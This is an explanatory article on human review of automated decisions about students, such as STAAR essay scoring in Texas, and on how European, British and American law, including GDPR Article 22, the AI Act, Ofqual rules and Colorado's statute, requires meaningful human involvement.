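# Human review of automated decisions about students, and its effect on parents' trust

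## Automated decisions about students and the people who check them

Schools, exam bodies and universities use software to mark work, admit and place students, predict who will fail, and flag misconduct or danger. An automated decision is an outcome for a student, such as a mark, a place or a sanction, that software produces or largely determines. Human review means that a person, the reviewer, checks the software's output before or after it takes effect. What a review can achieve depends a good deal on when it happens, and in Texas the score of a school essay can be reviewed at several points.

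### From an essay to a mark on the record

Texas tests pupils' reading and writing every spring, from third grade (ages eight and nine) to the second high-school English course, as part of the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness (STAAR). Each test includes an essay. According to the Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023), the scoring process starts with educators meeting to agree on scores for sample essays, and these samples set the boundaries between one score and the next.

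An automated scoring engine, which is not a chatbot, gives every English-language essay its first score. The testing company Cambium Assessment fits the engine's statistical models to essays that people have already scored. The models use features such as spelling, sentence variety and the meaning of the text to predict what two human readers would award, out of ten points.

Fixed rules automatically give a zero to essays that have eight words or fewer, consist mainly of text from the reading passage, or are mostly in Spanish. No person sees these essays before the scores go out. They made up about 10% of the 3.2 million essays from spring 2024, and nearly 16% of those in third grade, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, a technical report on the scoring engine.

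The state sent another 29% to human scorers. It picked 9% of all essays at random to check the engine, and about 4% because the wording or the score looked unusual. The largest group, 16.5%, went to people because the engine's estimated chance of matching a human score was low. The state counted each essay once, though an essay could qualify on more than one ground. Roughly six essays in ten were scored only by the engine. Human scorers do not see the engine's score. Two of them normally read each essay, and an expert decides the score if theirs are more than a point apart. The human score then replaces the engine's.

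Since December 2025, a person has also rescored a student's essay, without anyone having to ask, if the student's total falls within one point of the next performance level. A state law, House Bill 8, requires this only from the 2027–28 school year, but the state chose to start early, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Automatic ECR Rescoring for Students One Point from the Next Performance Level*.

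The result then goes to the school district, and later to parents through an online portal. Under the rules in the Texas Education Agency's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), a student who fails must receive extra instruction, and students generally have to pass both high-school English tests to graduate. A parent who doubts the score can ask for a human rescore, but only district staff can file the request, and the district pays $50 if the score does not improve.

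Districts filed 64,489 rescoring requests on the reading tests in spring 2026, three times as many as the year before, and the state raised more than 13,300 scores, according to KSAT's *STAAR rescoring requests triple after more Texas schools question computer grading* (2026). People, not the engine, had originally given 42% of the raised scores. That share looks high because people score only about a quarter of all responses, but the two figures are only loosely comparable because the hard and borderline essays go to people and districts choose which tests to send back.

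### What the software produces, and who acts on it

When software marks students' work, it produces a score, which the exam body or teacher enters on the record. Software can also check human markers by flagging marks that look wrong, and an examiner then decides what to do about them. England's exams regulator, Ofqual, does not allow AI to be the sole means of setting a student's mark in the qualifications it regulates, but Williamson (2026), in the Ofqual working paper *Principles of AI use in marking*, sees promise in this kind of quality assurance.

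In admission and placement, the software ranks applicants, matches children to schools or assigns a course level. Admissions staff may treat a ranking as advice, but a registrar usually just carries out a match. Some placements follow a rule so simple that few people would think of it as automated. For example, a 2023 Texas law automatically puts elementary pupils who do well in maths into advanced middle-school courses (Texas Scorecard, *TEA ‘Encouraged’ by 2026 STAAR Results for Grades 3-8*, 2026).

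A model calculates a student's risk of failure or dropout from records such as grades and attendance, and gives it as a probability or a risk band. The prediction goes to a teacher, counsellor or adviser, and nothing happens to the student until that person acts. This makes it decision support, meaning software output that a person is meant to weigh before deciding. It becomes an automated decision if the school ties a consequence to the score or if staff routinely follow it.

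Flags work in a similar way, but they also raise a suspicion about a student. Some programs label assignments as probably machine-written or pick out odd behaviour in exam videos, and a teacher or misconduct panel acts on those flags. Others pick out messages that may point to self-harm or violence, and a counsellor or principal acts on those. A false alarm can do harm before anyone reaches a formal decision. Ofqual has advised exam boards to treat detection tools as evidence but not as the sole basis for a finding, according to Digital Watch's *England’s Ofqual advises awarding bodies on AI risks in qualifications*.

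### Four arrangements

The software may decide without a person reviewing the decision at any stage. This is less common than it may seem, because most schools and exam bodies have some way for people to complain.

A system may require a person to approve each output. This arrangement has a human in the loop, meaning that a person must act before an automated output takes effect. Decision support also keeps a human in the loop, but the person makes the decision and considers the output along with other information, whereas an approver starts from a finished answer. In *AI and Human Oversight*, Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025) distinguish both from a human "on the loop", who supervises a system as it runs and steps in when something looks wrong, and a human "in command", who keeps final authority over the system and its purpose. They propose matching the arrangement to the risk and using the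 "on the loop" version only for low-risk uses.

Under the third arrangement, a person sees only the outputs that the system flags or that fall into a sample. Texas mainly works this way. So does New Hampshire, where people usually score 15% to 25% of essays, according to *NH is pausing its use of AI to grade standardized test essays* (Gibson, 2024). In 2024 the state went back to human scorers for every essay because it had new questions and no engine trained on them. When New Jersey extended machine scoring in 2026, with human scorers for flagged essays, the head of the state's teachers' union objected that people should check the machine's work, according to the Chinese-language news report *AI評分學生作文 新州全州測驗引批評* (World Journal).

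How well human review catches wrong scores depends heavily on the referral rule. Reviewers will not see a wrong score with a high confidence value unless the essay happens to be in the random sample. The Texas engine performed worse on the essays it referred, which suggests that its confidence values identify difficult cases. Williamson warns, however, that the confidence values of newer AI models do not necessarily track their accuracy. The random sample lets the state measure the engine's overall performance, and Texas uses the human scores to rebuild the models and rescore the essays. But the sample cannot reveal individual wrong scores outside it.

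Finally, a person may review a decision only on appeal, after a student or parent asks for it to be reconsidered. The outcome then depends on who can ask and what it costs. In 2026 Dallas submitted more than 5,100 reading tests for rescoring, and 34% received higher scores. North East, a district in San Antonio, submitted none because it had concluded that rescoring would not help its scores or campus ratings. Northside, a nearby district, used its own statistical model to choose 60 tests from a single campus, and three of them rose to a higher performance level, according to KSAT's *Requests to rescore STAAR tests triple statewide* (2026). These results don't show the scoring engine's error rate, because each district picked its tests differently. But a child's chance of a second reading depended partly on how the district expected rescoring to affect its own ratings.

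A decision that a person reviews only on appeal is still solely automated when it reaches the student, because no person was meaningfully involved before it took effect. Involvement is meaningful if the person has the authority, competence, information and time to change the outcome. An approver with four seconds per case may therefore add very little to software that decides alone. Some laws treat a decision differently depending on whether a person was meaningfully involved.

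### Why have a person, and why not

Software makes mistakes that a person would notice. Some STAAR questions ask only for a word or a number, and fixed rules decide whether the answer is right. Texas Public Radio's *After rescoring STAAR exams, 11 Texas districts seeing A-F grades improve* (2026) reports that about 27,200 students gained credit when subject experts reviewed such answers in 2026. The agency's example was a pupil who typed "ferst" for "first". The essay engine had scored none of these answers, so the episode is evidence only about rigid rules. More elaborate systems also make mistakes. Williamson cites research in which engines built on a language model gave undeservedly high scores to essays with their words shuffled.

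A person may also know things that are not in the data. A risk score based on attendance cannot distinguish truancy from a month in hospital unless somebody has entered the reason. This is a strong argument for human review of predictions, placements and discipline, but a weak one for exam marking, because Ofqual's rules require examiners to apply the same criteria to every student.

Ofqual's chief regulator, Sir Ian Bauckham, told MPs in January 2026 that students should be able to ask why they got a mark, and that appeals would be hard to run if AI were the primary marker (Heart, *'Cause for anxiety' over AI being used by students to cheat*, 2026). Naming a human reviewer does not settle who answers for the result, however. Kandikatla and Radeljić warn of a "moral crumple zone", in which the person nearest the system takes the blame for a failure they could neither see nor prevent. A teacher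 who must sign off a score without knowing how the software reached it is in that position.

According to the argument from respect, a student who has written something or faces a sanction is owed the attention of somebody who can understand the work or the case, even if software would reach the right answer more often. Kandikatla and Radeljić appeal to human dignity in this way for medicine and criminal justice. The argument seems to apply more easily to an expulsion than to a point for punctuation, and a reviewer who clicks through hundreds of cases does not give students the attention it requires.

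However, human review costs money and takes time. The Texas agency estimates that scoring every essay by hand would cost an extra $15 million to $20 million a year, require four to five times as many scorers, and delay results. That is about $5 or $6 for each of the 3.2 million students who took the reading tests in 2026, which some parents might consider cheap. The Texas Tribune (2024) reported that automation had already cut the state's need for temporary scorers from about 6,000 in 2023 to fewer than 2,000 in 2024. Review on appeal costs less but arrives late. The Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* reports that Dallas received its 2025 rescores weeks after the school year had ended.

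Human scorers are also inconsistent. In the 2024 random sample, two of them gave exactly the same score for a given trait on only about 60% to 74% of essays, depending on the grade and the trait, and the engine's models matched a human scorer about as often. A reviewer who changes an essay score may therefore have made a different judgment rather than corrected an error, which probably explains some of the scores that rose in 2026. Human markers can also be biased, and software that learns from their marks can pick up the bias and apply it to everyone. Williamson reports an argument by the assessment researcher Paul Newton that bias matters more to the public than random error does, because parents and students tolerate some unreliability in marking, but partiality violates the implicit agreement on which exams depend.

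The most damaging objection is that review may not work. Kandikatla and Radeljić quote Ben Green, a researcher on algorithms and public policy, who holds that people cannot do the oversight that policies expect of them, and that such policies lend legitimacy to faulty systems. One reason people fall short is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence points against it. Viberg, Cukurova and colleagues (2026) take a milder view in *Protecting and Promoting Human Agency in Education*, which followed a workshop of education researchers. They say that oversight is necessary but not sufficient, and that pressure to save money pushes institutions towards full automation anyway. Green's objection is strong against review that is only a formality, but weaker where scorers work without seeing the machine's answer, as in Texas, because they cannot defer to it.

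### What parental trust means

Parental trust is parents' willingness to rely on a school's or exam body's decisions about their child without checking each one. It differs from approval of AI in general, and a parent can have one without the other. For example, a father who uses a chatbot every day may still want a person to read his daughter's essay. If a mother has always found the school fair, she may accept a machine's score even though she dislikes AI.

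A teacher's trust in a tool, by contrast, is the teacher's readiness to act on its output. More of this trust is not always good for parents, because a teacher who accepts every alert will pass on every false alarm.

After rescoring requests in Texas tripled, Rachel White, who studies educational leadership at the University of Texas at Austin, told reporters that the increase pointed to "a bit of a trust problem" in the scoring, whether a machine or a person had done it. White was talking about educators who disagree with the scores. Districts file the requests, and they had other reasons to file more of them. Superintendents had heard from one another that rescoring could be worthwhile, and the free automatic rescores left money for further requests. The number of requests is therefore weak evidence of what parents think. A low number would not have shown that parents trusted the scores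 either, because many may not know that software scored the essay or that they can ask for a rescore.

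## When European and British law require a human decision or review

Whether a person was meaningfully involved matters most in data protection law, which governs how organisations use information about people. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts solely automated decisions, and Parliament recently loosened this restriction in Britain's version of the regulation. Schools and exam boards may also come under the EU's AI Act, which regulates certain systems even if a person makes the final decision. Exam boards in England also have to follow their regulator's rule on marking.

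Under data protection law, a school, exam board or university can work through five questions in order:

1. Is there a decision about a student, or only information that somebody may or may not use?
2. Does the decision have a legal effect on the student, or an effect of similar weight? A final grade or a refused place almost certainly does, and a score on a practice quiz probably does not.
3. Is it solely automated?
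4. If so, does the law allow it? In the EU the organisation needs an exception. In Britain it usually does not.
5. Which safeguards must the organisation provide?

If the answer to any of the first three questions is no, these particular rules do not apply, but other duties may. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by London's public-sector technology office (LOTI) and the law firm Shoosmiths, warns that public bodies will often have to give people human review and transparency under wider data protection law or other rules for the public sector.

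### Article 22 and its exceptions

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal effects for them or "similarly significantly affects" them. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling, that this is a prohibition, so an organisation can breach it even if the student never claims the right and nobody complains.

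There are three exceptions. An organisation may let software decide if this is necessary for entering into or carrying out a contract with the student. A private university could try to rely on this, but it would have to show that it needs the software to decide, and saving some staff time is unlikely to be enough. EU or national law may also authorise the decision, which suits a ministry or a state school better. The last exception, explicit consent, is a poor fit for schools because consent must be freely given, and a pupil who needs a mark or a place can hardly refuse.

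An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must at least give the student the right to have a person intervene, to put their own side, and to contest the decision. If a law authorises the decision, that law must contain suitable safeguards, which the court held include the same three rights. EU law therefore requires a person either to be meaningfully involved before the decision or to review it afterwards if the student asks. Students also have rights to notice and to information about the logic of the decision.

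The rules are stricter for sensitive data, such as information about health, ethnic origin or religion. A solely automated decision may rely on such data only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. A school can become subject to this restriction unintentionally if its attendance records include the reasons for absence, because a model that uses those records may be processing health data.

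Recital 71, part of the explanatory text at the front of the GDPR, includes the sentence "Such measure should not concern a child." Article 22 contains no such ban, and a recital can guide the interpretation of an article but cannot create a prohibition by itself. If the sentence were a strict ban, no country could pass a law that let software alone allocate secondary-school places. It seems more reasonable to conclude that the exceptions are narrower for children, and that a school relying on one needs a strong reason and good safeguards. The point matters less for universities, though some applicants are 17.

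### When a score is already the decision

SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay a loan and passes the scores to lenders. One lender turned down a woman the court calls OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held about her and to erase entries she believed were wrong. The company told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

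If this argument had succeeded, OQ could not have got an explanation from anyone. SCHUFA would not have owed her one, because it would have made no decision, and the lender did not know how the score was calculated. The Court of Justice of the European Union prevented this by reading the word "decision" broadly, holding that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the organisation that receives the score "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

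The same reasoning can apply to admissions. Suppose a company predicts how likely applicants are to finish a degree and sells universities a score from 0 to 100. At one university, an admissions officer signs every rejection, but the university turns down nearly everyone who scores below 40. Under the ruling, the company has probably made an automated decision by calculating the score, and the officer's signature does not change that. The company would need one of the Article 22 exceptions, and applicants would have the right to contest the score with a person at the company. At another university, officers read the whole file and regularly admit people with low scores. There the score is decision support, so Article 22 does not apply to it.

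Many universities will fall somewhere between the two, and the court did not say how much reliance on a score counts as "strongly". A close match between scores and outcomes doesn't prove that officers relied strongly on the scores, because a careful officer who had never seen them would reject many of the same applicants. A university could learn more by having officers decide a sample of files without the score and comparing the results with decisions made with it.

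The ruling applies less clearly if the university calculates the score itself, because the court was worried about a gap between three parties and here there are only two. But the university is then responsible for the whole process, so it still has to show that its officers do more than apply the score. Dropout predictions can raise the same problem. If a college buys a risk score and a bad score nearly always keeps a student off a course, the college will struggle to argue that the score was only advice.

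### The French university admissions case

France's data protection authority dealt with automated university admissions in 2017, before the GDPR took effect. At the time, French school-leavers applied to higher education through the Admission Post-Bac website and could list up to 24 choices. Selective courses could rank applicants using a decision-support tool that took account of marks, CVs or interviews. For non-selective courses, an algorithm ranked applicants by three criteria from the national education code: where they lived, their family situation and the order of their choices. It broke ties with random numbers. A second algorithm then made offers in three rounds, and the universities had no control over who got the places.

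After a complaint, inspectors visited the institute that ran the system. In *Décision n°2017-053 du 30 août 2017* (2017), a formal notice to the higher education ministry, the head of the CNIL concluded that the ministry had broken a 1978 French law that already prohibited decisions of this kind. An applicant whom the algorithm ranked too low had no other way onto the course, so the decision had legal effects. No person intervened before the decision or reconsidered it afterwards. The ministry answered complaints only by explaining that there were more applicants than places and that it had applied the legal criteria, without mentioning an algorithm.

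The notice gave the ministry three months to stop making such decisions by software alone and, in particular, to provide for a person who could take applicants' comments into account. It imposed no fine, but the ministry could face sanctions if it failed to comply.

Even a system this simple can benefit from a human reviewer, who can notice that it has an old address or that an applicant's family situation has changed. The ministry had no procedure for either case. A reviewer cannot, however, improve on a lottery between applicants who are otherwise equal.

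France introduced a new admissions procedure in autumn 2018, according to the Conseil constitutionnel's *Commentaire Décision n° 2020-834 QPC du 3 avril 2020* (2020). In an amendment published by the Assemblée nationale, the government explained that it had designed the new law to require human intervention in each application, in response to the notice. A parliamentary law committee still feared that universities' local algorithms would now decide without any human involvement. The government replied that the committee did not know how admissions panels work. Both agreed that a person should be involved, but they disagreed about whether the panels would do more than confirm a ranking.

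### The AI Act's duties for education

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, applies to systems, so a school can come under it even when a teacher makes every decision. Annex III of the Act lists the uses that make an AI system a high-risk system, which brings stricter duties, including human oversight. Four of them are in education:

- deciding who gets access or admission to an institution, or assigning people to institutions
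- evaluating learning outcomes, including when the results steer a student's learning
- assessing what level of education a person will receive or be able to access
- monitoring students for prohibited behaviour during tests

An essay-scoring engine like the one in Texas would count as evaluating learning outcomes, and software that flags odd behaviour in exam videos would count as monitoring. Other products are harder to classify. A detector for machine-written homework looks for prohibited behaviour, but arguably not "during tests". The list does not name dropout models, though one could qualify if a college uses it to decide which courses a student may take. Software that searches pupils' messages for signs of self-harm does not obviously fit any of the four categories. The European Commission has drafted guidelines on classifying systems, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the digital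 omnibus*.

Article 6(3) exempts a system on the list if it poses no significant risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, for example because it does not materially influence the decision. To qualify, the system must do one of four things:

- **Perform a narrow procedural task.** Sorting scanned application forms by course would be an example.
- **Improve work that a person has already finished.** A tool that polishes the wording of a teacher's feedback might qualify.
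- **Detect departures from earlier patterns of decisions.** The system must not replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review. A program that picks out examiners whose marks have drifted could fall under this.
- **Prepare for an assessment.** Translating applicants' documents before an admissions officer reads them is probably preparation.

However, a system that profiles people is always high-risk if its use is on the list. Profiling means using personal data to automatically evaluate something about a person, such as their reliability or behaviour. Nearly any prediction of how an applicant will do at university is profiling, so the exemptions will mostly apply to clerical tools. A provider that relies on an exemption must document its reasons before it puts the system on the market.

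Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, spot malfunctions, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article names explicitly. Article 26 covers the organisation that uses the system, such as a school or an exam board. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. Article 26 does not list time as a requirement, but it would be hard to argue that someone with four seconds per case has the necessary support.

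Neither the AI Act's oversight rule nor Article 22 of the GDPR requires a person to approve each result. A university might satisfy the AI Act by appointing someone to supervise an admissions system and step in when something looks wrong, but it could still breach Article 22 because the system would be rejecting individual applicants with nobody involved. Conversely, a ranking that admissions officers weigh carefully may fall outside Article 22 and still come from a high-risk system under the AI Act.

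The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation entered into force on 27 July (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026). It postponed the duties for systems in Annex III to 2 December 2027 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). Until then, a student in the EU who wants a person to look at an automated decision will mainly have to rely on the GDPR and national education law.

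### Britain's change from prohibition to safeguards

Britain kept the GDPR, including Article 22, when it left the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced that article with Articles 22A to 22D. According to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* (2026), the new articles have applied since 5 February 2026 and do not cover earlier decisions. The data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), formally became the Information Commission on 30 September 2026. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* (2026) quotes the regulator's description of the legal change as one "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards".

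The new articles are in the British version of the GDPR, formally titled *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling.

Article 22B keeps two restrictions on decisions made by software alone. If such a decision uses sensitive data, the organisation needs either the person's explicit consent or a substantial public interest together with a contract or a law. An organisation also cannot let software decide alone if its legal basis for using the data is a "recognised legitimate interest", a category of purposes that the law approves in advance.

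The safeguards in Article 22C require the organisation to tell people about significant decisions it has taken by software alone, and to let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Article 22D allows the government to add to these safeguards and, if Parliament approves, to specify by regulation which cases do or do not involve a person meaningfully and which effects count as significant.

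EU and British law treat universities differently if they automatically reject applicants based on a predicted-success score. A university in Dublin needs a contract, a law or explicit consent to justify this. A university in Manchester needs only an ordinary legal basis for using the data, but it must give applicants the safeguards. If the score also uses applicants' health records, the Manchester university faces restrictions close to the old prohibition. The SCHUFA ruling came after Britain left the EU, so it does not bind British courts, though they may take it into account.

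### What counts as meaningful involvement

The British regulator published draft guidance on the new articles on 31 March 2026. It lists "awarding grades" and personalised learning among the matters where a decision may have a significant effect, and it warns that a decision with little impact on most people can be significant for children. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a person is meaningfully involved if they:

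- review the decision at a point where this can really affect the outcome
- are able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change it
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks
- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision

The person has to do this for every decision, before it takes effect, and the organisation should keep a record of what they did. Designing the system or typing in the data does not count. Spot checks are not enough, because they would leave some decisions unchecked.

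Under the draft, a British exam board that copied the Texas arrangement would be making solely automated decisions about every essay that nobody read, however good its random sample was. A right of appeal would not change this. The draft gives the example of a bank that reviews a credit limit only if the customer challenges it, and treats the limit as a solely automated decision.

Under the British draft, a system that only applies a simple rule set by a person, such as which payment cards a shop accepts, does not make a decision of its own. A school that gives places to the children who live nearest could argue that its software only measures distances. But the French authority found that Admission Post-Bac made a solely automated decision, even though it applied criteria that people had written into law. An organisation that works in both countries would be wise not to rely on the British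 reading.

The guidance does not appear to be final yet. The ICO closed the consultation on 29 May (ICO, 2026), and the project list on its *Technology* page schedules the final version for winter 2026. There was no sign of it by early December. The regulator must also write a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions (Leiu, 2026, *Automated decision-making*). The code was still forthcoming on 9 November, according to Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026). For now, the draft criteria are a school's best guide to the regulator's thinking, but the details could change.

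### Can pressing a button avoid the rules?

Critics have long objected that laws about solely automated decisions are easy to avoid. An organisation can avoid having to provide the safeguards by having someone press a button before each decision takes effect and describing the software as decision support. A student could then be worse off than under full automation, with no real human decision and no right under these articles to demand one.

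Both versions of the law address the objection on paper. The British text requires meaningful human involvement, and under the SCHUFA ruling a score can be the decision even if somebody else formally signs it. But findings by the British regulator, the ICO, suggest that the objection is serious in practice. *Meaningful human involvement*, a chapter of the ICO's report on automated recruitment, reports that most employers thought their tools only supported decisions, but the evidence indicated that many of these decisions were solely automated. In one case study, a manager trained to review every candidate looked properly at those the software marked green but only glanced at those marked red before rejecting them. The ICO regards those rejections as solely automated, although a person clicked on each one.

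Admissions offices with thousands of applications are under similar pressure. The case study also shows that human involvement can differ within one process. Only applicants with high scores get a real reader, although those with low scores have the most reason to want one. An admissions director who checks only the files of successful applicants would miss this.

It is harder to find out whether staff were meaningfully involved, because a rejected applicant cannot see whether an officer spent ten minutes on the file or two seconds. An organisation that believes its staff are meaningfully involved will not tell applicants about a right to human intervention, so few will ask for it. The records that the draft guidance recommends would help, particularly if they show how long reviewers took and what they looked at, but a name and a tick would not be enough. A future government could also use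 Article 22D to make the test of meaningful involvement stricter or more lenient.

### Ofqual's rule on marking

In September 2023, Ofqual wrote to all the awarding organisations it regulates in England, including exam boards, to confirm that they may not use AI as the sole marker of students' work. This rule applies even if a student can appeal to a person afterwards. It is stricter than British data protection law, which would generally allow marking by AI alone if students had the safeguards.

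Part of the reason is the wording of Ofqual's existing regulations, which require human judgement in marking decisions and, according to Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work*, define an assessor as "a person who undertakes marking or the review of marking". Ofqual (2024) is also concerned that AI marking could be biased or inaccurate, and that nobody could see how the software had arrived at a mark. It chose to be cautious because grades affect what students can go on to do, and because the system issues about 11 million certificates a year. For similar reasons, it told awarding organisations in December 2023 that using AI as the only remote invigilator of an exam was unlikely to comply.

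Ofqual repeated the rule in January 2026 and placed more emphasis on students' expectations. In Ofqual's *Using AI in marking* (2026), Jo Handford and Joanna Williamson describe qualifications as a social contract, in which students work for years on the understanding that trained examiners will mark their papers. They add that students must be able to challenge a mark, which is difficult if nobody can reliably explain it.

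Some of these reasons are more durable than others. Better software could reduce errors and bias, and the authors write that AI is not ready "for the moment". The argument from expectations depends on what students and parents want, which may also change. The problem of explanation may last longer, since a model can produce a fluent justification that has little to do with how it reached the mark. Human examiners can't always explain a mark well either, but a second examiner can read the script and judge it independently.

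The rule covers only regulated qualifications, so it does not stop a school from using AI to mark its own mock exams or a university from using it on coursework. It also does not affect computer marking that follows answer keys set by experts, which Ofqual does not regard as AI. It would not have prevented the calculated grades of 2020, which came from a statistical model and not from marking scripts. The rule prohibits AI only as the sole marker, so exam boards may still combine human and AI marking. However, an examiner who merely confirmed the software's marks would raise the same doubts as the manager who glanced at the red candidates.

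## When American law requires a human decision or review

U.S. federal law has no counterpart to Article 22 of the GDPR. Students have no general right to have a person make a decision instead of an automated system, or review an automated decision afterwards. Older rules on special education and school discipline sometimes have the effect of requiring a human decision or review, and a few states have begun to write laws about automated decisions, mostly covering businesses.

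Members of Congress introduced more than 150 AI bills in 2023 and 2024, but Congress passed none, according to Colorado Politics' *Trump targets Colorado AI law with executive order* (2025). In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order meant to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and Colorado passed a new AI law five months later.

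The US Department of Education has issued guidance on AI but no binding rule about reviewing automated decisions. In a July 2025 letter, it told schools they could spend federal grants on AI for purposes such as tutoring and career advice. It also set out principles for responsible use, including that AI should support teachers and not replace them. A district could cite the letter as a reason to keep people in charge of decisions, but the letter gives parents no right to a review.

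### No single measure in special education

The Individuals with Disabilities Education Act (IDEA) governs how public schools identify and teach children with disabilities. A school may not rely only on a single measure or assessment to decide whether a child has a disability or what programme the child needs. It must draw on several sources, including information from the parents. A group of qualified professionals and the parent then decides whether the child is eligible.

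If a program gives a seven-year-old a 90% chance of having dyslexia, the school cannot rely on that figure alone to decide whether the child has it. This limit also covers paper tests, so it applies whether or not the program counts as AI. Parents who disagree with the school's evaluation can also ask for an independent one at public expense. The school must then pay for it or defend its own evaluation at a hearing.

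A school could fairly easily satisfy the ban on a sole criterion by adding a second program that relies on the same reading scores. The group decision probably protects children better, because it includes the parent and people who know the child. But both requirements cover only special education. They do not cover dropout predictions, places in advanced maths, or the use of the same software to choose reading exercises, which is not an evaluation.

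### The hearing before a suspension

In 1971, the public schools in Columbus, Ohio, suspended Dwight Lopez and dozens of other students after a disturbance in a school lunchroom. Lopez said he had only been a bystander, but the school gave him no hearing. In *Goss v. Lopez* (1975), the Supreme Court held 5–4 that this violated the constitutional right to due process. Before suspending a student for up to ten days, a public school must tell the student the accusation. If the student denies it, the school must explain its evidence and listen to the student's side.

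The hearing for a short suspension can be a brief conversation a few minutes after the incident, without lawyers or witnesses. If a student is dangerous or likely to keep disrupting the school, staff can remove the student first and hold the hearing as soon as practicable. Longer suspensions and expulsions may require a more formal procedure.

A public school therefore cannot let software suspend students on its own, because somebody has to listen to them. But that person can be the assistant principal who received the software's alert and already believes it. The court did not require further investigation, although it expected that hearing the student would sometimes lead a school to investigate.

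Grades get much less protection. In *Board of Curators of the University of Missouri v. Horowitz* (1978), the Supreme Court held that a university did not have to hold a hearing before dismissing a medical student for poor academic performance. A student who thinks software misjudged an essay would have an even weaker case. These constitutional rules generally do not apply to private schools.

### When nobody can check the score

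A school can show a student a threatening message and ask what it meant, but a risk score is much harder to explain if the company that calculates it keeps the method secret. A federal court in Texas dealt with this problem in a case about teachers, *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017).

Houston's school district used SAS software to estimate how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results, and it could dismiss teachers with low scores. SAS treated its formulas as trade secrets, so neither the teachers nor the district could check a score. The district acknowledged that correcting one teacher's score would require rerunning the analysis for the whole district, which might change other teachers' scores.

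The judge rejected several of the teachers' claims but allowed their claim about fair procedure to go to trial, because they had no meaningful way to check that their scores were correct. The district settled later that year, before trial, and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not verify.

Students could use the same reasoning to challenge an expulsion based on a secret score, but the ruling does not bind other courts. They would also have to show that the decision took away something the Constitution protects, which a suspension does but a disappointing grade usually does not. A human reviewer would not have been enough in Houston, because the reviewer couldn't have recalculated the score either.

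### Colorado's right to a review

Colorado has come closer to a general right of review with *Senate Bill 26-189*, which replaces a 2024 law that never took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed the bill on 14 May 2026, according to National Law Review's *Colorado's SB 26-189* (2026). It applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027 and covers software whose output "materially influences" a "consequential decision".

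Under the act, a consequential decision is one about a person's access to, eligibility for or selection for any item on a list that includes jobs, housing, insurance and "an education enrollment or an education opportunity". University admission clearly counts. A scholarship or a place on a selective course probably does too, although the act does not define an education opportunity. The act excludes "classroom personalization" and routine academic administration unless they materially influence a consequential decision. It therefore does not cover software that picks a pupil's next maths exercise, but it could cover software that decides who may take advanced maths.

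An output materially influences a decision if it is more than a minimal factor and affects the outcome, for example by ranking applicants or narrowing the field. The law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner points out in *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026) that the act has no general exception for outputs that a person reviews. Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado’s New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026) gives the example of a manager who looks at an AI ranking and mainly interviews the candidates at the top. An admissions officer who worked down a ranked list in the same way would probably bring the university under the act.

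In October, draft rules from Colorado's Department of Law presumed that a score had materially influenced a decision if the decision-maker had seen the score and the decision agreed with it (Mondaq, *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules*, 2026). The organisation could rebut this presumption, for instance by showing that the decision-maker had independently analysed substantial primary evidence. For an admissions office, that evidence would be the application itself.

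If a covered decision goes against a student, the student can ask for "meaningful human review and reconsideration". The reviewer must have the authority to override the decision and training in how to review it. The reviewer must also know the system's limits and the main factors behind its output, consider the available primary evidence, and "not default to the system output". The last condition targets automation bias, but it will be hard to enforce in a single case, because a reviewer who agrees with the software after careful thought leaves much the same record as one who deferred to it. The definition does not mention time.

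Students can also have inaccurate personal data corrected, such as a wrong attendance record, but this right does not cover predictions or scores, including risk scores.

### The "commercially reasonable" limit and enforcement

In Colorado, an organisation must provide human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The state adopted rules on this standard on 19 November 2026. According to National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026), the relevant factors include the potential harm, the cost, whether a review is technically feasible and whether qualified staff are available. An organisation that refuses a review on these grounds must support its refusal with specific evidence.

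The October draft presumed that a review was reasonable only when someone faced a severe and irreversible loss of a basic need, such as food or shelter, so the presumption would not have helped a rejected applicant. A small private college would still find it hard to justify refusing a second reading, since it already has the file and employs admissions officers. A university that rejects 50,000 people a year has a better argument if most of them ask for one, though it could also more easily afford the extra staff.

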